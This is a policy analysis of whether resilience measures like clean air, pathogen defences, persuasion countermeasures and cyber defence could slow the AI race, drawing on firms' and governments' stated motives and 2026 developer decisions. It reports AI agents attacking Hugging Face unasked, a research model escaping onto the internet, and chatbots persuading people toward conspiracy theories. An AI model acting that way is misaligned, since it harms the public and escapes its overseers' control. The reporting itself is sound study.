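Buterin estimates that combining several defences could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He imagines cleaner air cutting transmission by a factor of 4, instant notice of infection by a factor of 3 because people would isolate at once, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. He argues that this would stop even measles, which one person passes on to between 12 and 18 others where nobody is immune. A factor of 18 would be just enough, but a factor of 10 would not, unless many people had been vaccinated.

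The measured effects are mostly smaller. For air, the Georgia schools correspond to a factor of about 1.9 and the more favourable analysis of the Australian homes to 1.1. For isolation, the nearest real example is Slovakia, which tested most of its population in late 2020 and told people who tested positive to quarantine with their households. In counties with two rounds of testing, the share of people infected fell by 58 per cent in a week, a factor of 2.4, although other restrictions were also in force. Compliance with isolation is often poor. In British surveys during the first year of the pandemic, about 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated.

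Evidence on boosting general immunity is mixed. The BCG tuberculosis vaccine, which seems to strengthen some general defences, didn't protect health workers from Covid-19 in a large trial. In a German trial of 450 people over eight weeks, 2.2 per cent of those using an antihistamine nasal spray caught Covid-19, compared with 6.7 per cent of those using a placebo. The difference is a factor of 3, twice the factor Buterin assumed, but it is based on only 20 infections.

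Without the spray, these results multiply to between 2.7 and 4.6. With it, the product would be between 8 and 14, close to Buterin's range. However, none of the studies measured transmission directly. Differences in infections build up over several rounds of spread, which can exaggerate a defence's effect, while infections caught outside the protected building can hide it.

Even if Buterin's factors are right, incomplete adoption sharply reduces their product. If cleaner air cuts transmission fourfold, but only in the places where half of it happens, total transmission falls to five-eighths of its original level, a reduction of only 1.6 times. The table shows the same calculation for all three defences.

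| Adoption of each defence | Reduction if adoption of each is unrelated | Reduction if the same part of society adopts all three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 7.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 90% | 11 times | 6.7 times |
| 100% | 18 times | 18 times |

Reaching even the bottom of Buterin's range would take about 88 per cent adoption of all three. Without a public programme, the outcome would probably be closer to the right-hand column, because schools and families that buy filters are also likely to buy tests.

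Multiplying the factors also assumes that each defence works as well on the infections the others miss as it does on infections overall. Suppose that 40 per cent of infections happen at home and 60 per cent in public buildings. Clean air that stops three-quarters of the infections in public buildings cuts the total by a factor of 1.8. Isolation that stops nine-tenths of them cuts it by a factor of 2.2. Multiplying these factors gives almost 4, but the two defences together achieve only 2.4, because they prevent many of the same infections and neither prevents infections at home.

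Smaller reductions can still matter a great deal. Someone with the original strain of Covid-19 infected about three others on average, so even 50 per cent adoption of each defence would nearly have stopped its spread, if people adopted each one independently of the others. Buterin was also describing a world in which AI had already transformed manufacturing by 2030. His estimate is plausible for what such equipment might eventually do, but no country could rely on it now.

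### Whether AI favours attackers in biology

Casey Aveggio and three RAND colleagues concluded in August 2025 that biology gives attackers a distinct advantage. The summary *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) lists four reasons: pathogens spread faster than anyone can make vaccines, attacks cost much less than defences, an attacker needs only one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and an attacker can fail repeatedly. Defenders have better access to money, equipment and knowledge, but cheaper biotechnology and AI could erode that advantage. Clean air and respirators work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified, so defenders who use them don't have to predict which airborne pathogen an attacker will choose.

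Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because a model's advice can improve with every release and physical defences can't. The personal blog *The Defender's Advantage* argues the opposite, on the grounds that a system for detecting new germs and designing treatments gets more useful with each threat, while every attacker has to start again. Its author is about 76 per cent confident that defenders will have a lasting advantage if governments fund and regulate the technology properly, and rejects slowing down because it would hold back defenders but not attackers.

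The best experiment so far found no advantage for beginners with access to AI, but it used old models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Of those who could use AI chatbots, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five) of those who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

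The result might reflect how much laboratory work depends on hands-on experience. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause from the participants' conversations with the chatbots, which had often given bad advice. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find that AI helps more.

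Other evidence also suggests that the danger is growing. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their country while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds hadn't yet been crossed (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Attackers therefore probably keep their existing advantage, but it is unclear how much AI has added to it.

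### Can resilience deter an attack?

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that the older ways of deterring attackers, blocking them or threatening to punish them, are becoming insufficient as biological tools spread. They propose making attackers doubt that an attack would succeed, spread widely or bring any strategic gain. Their plan includes attribution, which means quickly working out where an outbreak came from and whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, so that attackers expect they would probably be discovered and have less reason to try.

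This reasoning fits governments best, since they have goals that an attack might fail to achieve. Ken Alibek, a former Soviet official, later wrote that Soviet leaders saw a military opportunity in smallpox once the world had stopped vaccinating against it, which suggests that vulnerability can encourage states to develop weapons. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not be deterred by a smaller expected toll, and it can switch methods. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to hurt anyone with anthrax in 1993 and then killed people with nerve gas. The anthrax attack failed because of the cult's incompetence rather than Tokyo's defences, but the switch shows that making one weapon less useful doesn't remove the wish to attack. Resilience can't deter accidents, but it would still reduce the harm they cause.

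The report's long list of recommendations also shows how much of this system the United States doesn't have. Early warning, emergency trials and manufacturing reserves that exist only as proposals are unlikely to deter attackers.

### How far AI persuades people

In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest experiments on AI persuasion, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with one of 19 AI models. A conversation of about nine minutes with GPT-4o, released in 2024, moved people's views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who hadn't discussed the question. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later. Training and instructing a model to persuade raised the immediate effect to about 16 points, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

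Another team, led by Hause Lin, tested AI persuasion during real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved people who leaned towards Donald Trump by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters by about 1.5. Effects in Canada and Poland in 2025 were closer to 10 points. These effects are larger than those researchers usually find for political advertisements. However, the participants had volunteered and kept talking, while a foreign government would first have to get voters into a conversation.

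Researchers disagree about how much tailoring arguments to the listener helps. In a 2025 study of 900 people by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in short debates when it had basic facts about the person it was debating, such as age and political party. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring added less than a point.

They found that using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and that extra training for persuasion could bring a small open model up to the level of a much larger one. If that holds for newer models, having the best AI gives a government little extra power to persuade, so defences against persuasion can't do much to reduce the value of a lead. A future model might not follow this pattern, and Buterin takes seriously the possibility of a superhuman persuader.

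### Notes, warnings and fact-checks

The social network X lets volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. A 2025 study of about 40,000 posts estimated that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. An earlier study found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the system. More than 90 per cent of volunteers' notes are never shown to the public. In 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes too, which could speed up the writing, but the notes still need human ratings before they appear.

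Prebunking warns people about common manipulation tricks before they meet them. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements and asked some viewers a question within a day. Those viewers recognised a manipulative technique about 5 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video. Later experiments with more than 11,000 people found that the benefit of some texts and videos lasted about a month, while the benefit of online games faded faster. Reminders made the benefits last longer. These studies mostly measured whether people could spot manipulation, not whether they resisted it or voted differently.

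Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to reduce its persuasiveness very little. In a 2025 experiment with 1,601 Americans, AI-written policy arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average. Labelling the arguments as AI-written made no significant difference, even though most readers believed the label.

AI fact-checking has produced mixed results. In an experiment with about 2,200 people published in 2024, an AI correctly identified 90 per cent of false headlines, but its advice didn't, on average, help readers tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. Conversations with an AI worked much better in a study by Thomas Costello and colleagues the same year. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against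 it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months.

In early 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that the same kind of system can also promote conspiracy theories. More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which increased belief when told to argue for the theory about as effectively as it reduced belief when told to argue against it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading false beliefs. Whether the model protects or misleads people therefore depends on who writes its instructions.

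Spending on these defences is small compared with investment in generative AI. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI for work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

### Which fears these defences reach

Biodefence mainly protects people from accidents and small groups. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the argument that controls on information and materials can stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state. A state has its own laboratories and doesn't need to order DNA from a company that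 screens its customers.

Some American officials see biodefence as protection against rival states. DVIDS (2026), the US military's news service, reported that Robert Kadlec, a senior defence official, told a National Defense University event that the aim was to keep the country from being vulnerable to "biological blackmail". A government with better AI might design a virus, secretly vaccinate its own people and threaten to release it. Filters, respirators and quick vaccine production would weaken that threat, and so reduce one danger of losing the race. They would do nothing about better drones, lost export markets or a rival's faster economic growth. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that faster defensive technology would do much to stop great powers from using AI and biotechnology against each other, and favours putting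 more effort into alliances and political institutions.

Informational defences bear more directly on rivalry, because governments already accuse each other of interfering in elections. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after officials alleged a Russian-backed campaign on social media. A government that trusted its voters to resist such campaigns would have one less reason to worry about a rival's AI. But the evidence for notes and warnings comes from single posts and short tests, so it gives leaders little reason for that confidence.

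These defences can also increase a government's power over its own citizens. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese police had used an anti-fraud app to identify some people who had visited foreign financial news sites, and had then questioned them. Buterin prefers AI that runs on a person's own device and acts in that person's interests. He warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralised defence and use it for attack. Personal AI assistants would be harder for one government to control, but their makers could still influence what millions of people believe.

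### Compared with cyber defence

The table sets these defences beside cyber defence.

| Defence | Does it need a frontier model? | Could a rival recognise it as harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws with AI | Often, for the hardest flaws | Rarely, because intruders use the same tools |
| Clean air and respirators | No | Usually |
| Sewage testing | No | Mostly |
| Vaccines and DNA screening | Sometimes, or specialised biological AI | Mostly, though vaccine research can involve dangerous germs |
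| Crowd-sourced notes and advance warnings | No | Mostly, unless they target the rival's own media |
| AI fact-checkers and personal assistants | Perhaps, against a very persuasive AI | Rarely, because new instructions can turn them into persuaders |

Physical biodefence adds the least to a capability race, because a country can buy filters and respirators without training a better model, and its rivals can buy the same ones. Secrecy can still cause alarm. If a government quietly vaccinated its soldiers against a disease that wasn't spreading anywhere, a rival might reasonably wonder whether it planned to use that disease as a weapon.

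National plans don't always separate biodefence from the capability race. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want a new American institute to develop frontier biological AI, and they link resilience to American leadership in biotechnology and to less dependence on medicines from China. They also recommend talks with China about the danger of biological tools spreading. A Chinese official could see the filters as harmless and the institute as a competitor. Biological AI is also useful to attackers, and Owens reports that Anthropic withholds some biological abilities from general users of its most capable model.

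The effect of informational defences on the race depends largely on how capable a defender's AI has to be. Buterin hopes that a person helped by a slightly weaker AI could resist a superhuman persuader. If so, countries could rely on models some way behind the frontier. If the defender's AI had to match the attacker's, every improvement in persuasion would give other countries a reason to build a better model, and defensive AI would speed up the race.

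## What firms, governments and surveys say drives the race

Better defences can calm a race only if competitors are racing partly out of fear of harm, and the defences protect against that harm. Most of the reasons company leaders and officials have given for hurrying come down to profit and growth, military power, prestige, fear of a rival's dominance or fear of misuse. They often give several of these reasons in a single speech.

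### Money and market position

Anthropic's prospectus for a public share sale, leaked in September 2026, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and points to Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion.

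Spending plans suggest that these hopes are serious. In February 2026, Amazon told investors it expected capital spending of about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected $175 billion to $185 billion. Much of this money pays for data centres that run AI. Shareholders and lenders provide it because they expect revenue from customers to repay them.

Spending is weaker evidence of why companies hurry. A new data centre can both serve current customers and train the next model, and a company may also build one because it fears being left behind. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a bigger risk in building too slowly and being late to superintelligence. The loss he feared was to his company's place in the industry, and resilience measures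 such as stronger power grids and cleaner air wouldn't reduce it.

Resilience could even make the race more profitable. Hospitals and banks that can cope with AI's failures will probably buy more AI, including some defensive AI from the same developers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use, told a White House meeting in September 2026 that "safety is how trust is earned".

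### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about how caution, profit and rivalry with China relate. In January 2026 he thought substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he had changed his mind, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

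His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

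Both reasons concern accidents. In terms of the first section's formula, Amodei had raised his estimate of the expected harm from hurrying. He was no less afraid of losing to China. He recommended pacing partly because, if companies coordinated, they would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead.

In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes. If they slow down by more than this, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him warning that Chinese projects might then lose control of their AI, and that even if they didn't, they could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with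 AI-driven drones)".

The lead therefore limits how long American companies can slow down for caution. If they are eight months ahead, they can take up to eight extra months. Resilience could extend that time, because if a Chinese lead were less dangerous, Americans could risk falling a little behind. But resilience would have to protect against the dangers Amodei names, such as drones. Patched software and air filters don't stop drones, and China would have good reason to worry about defenses that can.

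Amodei would rather gain more time for safety by protecting the American lead. He wants the United States to stop selling China AI chips and the machines that make them, and to prevent Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which raised the possibility that Beijing would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Amodei's approach might give American companies that extra time but also make China more afraid of losing.

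*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws on testing, outside evaluators and the speed of AI development, and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, including delaying its next model. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so defence is part of his case for continuing to build it.

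Anthropic's strategy has a similar tension. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful practices can succeed commercially, pushing competitors to adopt them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Amodei's view that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and doubts that spreading them is worth the extra speed. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

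### The staff letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers in a saved copy of the list, 267 of them anonymous. The letter's website lists 1,171 signers, and the programmer Simon Willison puts the number at 1,324.

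The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They said every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

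The letter doesn't separate commercial pressure from fear of a rival country, and the personal comments beneath it clarify this only a little. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote about "international competitive pressures", while his colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. Anthropic has given a similar reason for not pausing by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation the world lacks.

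The signers wanted the option to slow down partly so that society would have time to develop security measures. This is the reverse of the argument that better defences would lead to a slowdown. If the race moves too fast for good defences to be built, they can't slow it.

### What American officials say

American officials have given all five kinds of reason. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay in the national security publication Lawfare, collects many of their statements. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described a race for "global dominance" and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The wording on its website has since changed slightly. Trump has told the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*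 now refers to "economic and security" benefits, which may only be a softer way of saying the same thing.

The plan also appeals to prestige by comparing the AI race to the space race, which the United States won. Basu says Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Defences against cyberattacks or disease do not make that kind of victory less attractive.

Other officials have talked more about the fear of falling behind China. Vice President JD Vance worried that if the United States paused to focus on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, warned that a country that fell behind China in AI would fall behind in everything, including its economy, military and schools. Cyber and biological defences would address only part of the danger Schumer described, since they wouldn't help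 a country whose science or industry had fallen behind.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came closest to stating the trade-off in the first section's formula. He said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. Defences that make accidents less harmful further strengthen the case for speed for someone who already believes this. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai interprets one of its clauses as an attempt to stop AI companies from interrupting or changing their services during national security missions.

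The administration also worries about misuse. On 2 June Trump signed an order that directs parts of the government to prioritise AI-enabled cyber defence and sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order less than two weeks earlier. But there is little sign that work on defence has made the administration less eager to win. In September six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House whose terms Basu summed up as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House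 had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### China and Europe

Mazarr says Chinese experts foresee a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They also expect open-source models to win China influence abroad, even if those models are less powerful. Chinese policy documents mostly fit this description. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but set no date for reaching AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should focus on applications and become self-reliant in AI. He also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

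But governments and companies can see the competition as gradual and still take it seriously. China's national AI plan of 2017 described AI as a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent" warfare was on the way. Some Chinese companies also have goals well beyond adoption. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

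Mazarr's description therefore seems right about published policy, but governments rarely publish what frightens them most. If it is also right about what Chinese leaders privately believe, they have less fear of sudden defeat, so resilience would do less to reassure them. Their call for self-reliance suggests a different worry, that the United States will cut off China's supply of advanced chips. China could ease that worry by building its own chip factories, but not by securing its hospitals.

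European leaders mostly talk about growth and independence. In February 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that the AI race was far from over and that any country could still take the lead. Two months later the Commission published a plan for large AI computing centres in Europe. Europeans worry about depending on American technology as well as Chinese, especially since the June 2026 order that cut allied countries off from two of Anthropic's models. Guaranteed access to American models would ease this worry much more than a stockpile of vaccines would.

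### A race without a finish line

Many of these statements assume that someone can win the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, because a country can always build a more dangerous system and its rivals can usually catch up. The leader could win a lasting military victory only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its competitor, disable it permanently or threaten it into submission.

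Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI knowledge leaks too quickly for a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned step by step before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model. Competitors had learned from o1's release that the method worked, which was the most important thing to know. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson add that being first doesn't guarantee lasting profits, because customers can switch to a cheaper or more convenient model.

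How far American companies can slow down under Amodei's limit depends partly on how much Chinese companies copy from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are eight months ahead and decide to work at half speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up in 16 months. But if half of Chinese progress comes from copying American work, it slows to three-quarters speed, and catching up takes 32 months. American companies could then be more cautious than Amodei's rule seems to allow. His proposals to stop copying would help preserve the American lead, but they would also make Chinese progress depend less on American speed.

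Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. A few countries have kept theirs for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because both depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. They also concede that AI that improves itself could give its owner a durable lead if each improvement sped up the next. They doubt that this would continue for long, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. Their essay appeared in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei described. Faster progress makes the exception for self-improving AI more important, although it doesn't necessarily produce a lasting lead, since followers may speed up too.

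Investors also seem to expect AI companies to keep large profits, since they value them in the trillions. The investors may be wrong, or the market may be big enough for several winners. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the stakes are already lower than most politicians believe, and explaining this to politicians might calm the race as much as building new defences.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys have mostly asked how fast AI should develop and what people worry about, which is only indirect evidence of why firms and governments race. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US research group, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between safety rules and speed. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant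 fewer rules. The results suggest that voters aren't pushing politicians to hurry, though the answers might have been different if the question had mentioned losing to China.

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three per cent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Many researchers therefore fear authoritarian uses of AI, but they could worry about rulers controlling their own people without expecting those rulers to attack another country.

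Neither survey included a question on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The closest evidence still comes from RAND's exercises, in which players who believed in such an advantage gave more aggressive advice. Researchers could ask officials how badly it would hurt their country if a rival reached AGI a year before it did, then ask again after describing defences that had passed a realistic test. If the answers barely changed, resilience would be unlikely to calm their governments.

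### How far to trust stated motives

People who talk about the race often want something from their audience. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted material. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who argued that a ban on state AI laws was important in the race against China. Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race gives companies a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. Officials who want bigger budgets benefit from the same argument.

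Warnings about AI can also serve a company's interests. Quartz described an essay Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a positioning statement, and noted that Anthropic updated its chatbot on the same day. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and the company in front has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language of the staff letter. In its own statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

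Statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that this sometimes happens, but says that at other times the company doesn't do the right thing. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus seems to go against its interests because it might scare off investors, but companies also list risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

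Claims to fear a rival can speed up a race even when they are insincere. Arbel and Tokson argue that calling AI development a race can help to create one, since each country sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. But if a company or government uses fear of China mainly as an excuse, better defences will remove the excuse but not the real motive. The table lists the stated motives without assessing whether they are sincere.

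| Motive | Who states it | Defences that could weaken it | Likely effect of those defences on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and growth | Developers and all three governments | None, and customers who feel safer may buy more AI | None, or slightly faster |
| Military power | American and Chinese defence officials | Hardened military networks, protection against drones, secure means of retaliation | Slower if the prize shrinks, faster if rivals see a threat |
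| Prestige | The Trump administration, and China in its 2017 plan | None | None |
| Fear of attack or coercion by a rival | Vance and Amodei | Protected power grids and networks, fast vaccine production, voters who can resist manipulation | Slower, if leaders trust the defences |
| Fear of depending on a rival | European and Chinese leaders | Few, since this calls for guaranteed access or domestic suppliers | Little |
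| Fear of misuse by small groups | Amodei, many researchers and the American government | Software repairs, DNA screening, clean air, disease surveillance | Possibly faster, because one reason for caution weakens |

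## Developers' decisions to train, release or hold back

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models they believed would be dangerous without safeguards. They also paused training, shelved one model and delayed another. The companies usually gave reasons, so these decisions are the most direct evidence of whether resilience encourages developers to take more risks.

If resilience leads developers to take more risks, they would likely cite stronger outside defences, such as patched software or screened DNA orders, when they release a more dangerous model or relax its safeguards. If resilience calms competition instead, they would likely slow down or accept a smaller lead as those defences improve. Outside defences work whichever company's model an attacker uses, whereas a developer's own safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, protect people only from that developer's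 model. A company that releases a model because its filters have improved is therefore not relying on society's resilience.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations | Defenders need a head start, and its filters aren't ready |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone | Better filters |
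| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September (date reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 6 October | Anthropic relaxes its cyber filters for more vetted defenders | Defenders need better tools |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone | Strong filters |
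| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | No reason found that involves outside defences |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next big training run | Security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a halt to general releases of new frontier models | Its filters need to improve |

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and that defenders had to act first. Weak outside defences were therefore one reason for holding the model back. But Anthropic made wider release depend on filters that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It didn't say how many flaws defenders had to fix first.

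Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, saying its filters had become robust enough. The filters are separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would reliably defeat the filters, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

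Anthropic made the filters broader than it would have liked so that it could release Fable sooner. The filters sent most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to the older model. Better protection led to an earlier release, as critics of resilience would predict, but the protection was the company's own. Outside defences were still far behind. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, while many organisations take weeks to install a patch.

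Outside defences played a larger part in October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had by then helped to uncover more than 100,000 software flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks, while the company's public models continued to refuse most cyber work. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced further help for power grids, water systems and open-source software, and admitted that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

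Anthropic had therefore relaxed its safeguards for some users while it still considered society's defences inadequate. This is the reverse of what the opposing argument implies, but it makes sense because defenders most need strong tools when they are badly exposed. Between the two arguments, a developer can justify wider access to a dangerous model whether defences are good or bad.

The April announcement also gives some support to critics who think defensive AI intensifies the race. Anthropic wrote that the new cyber abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". That was an appeal to governments, and it doesn't show that Anthropic trained any model sooner for that reason.

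### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI paused some of its training at least three times between July and October. The first followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reported that Sam Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

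The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described the internal changes it had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Better security at hospitals and banks wouldn't have kept the model off the internet, but it might have made an escape less harmful and so made a pause seem less urgent.

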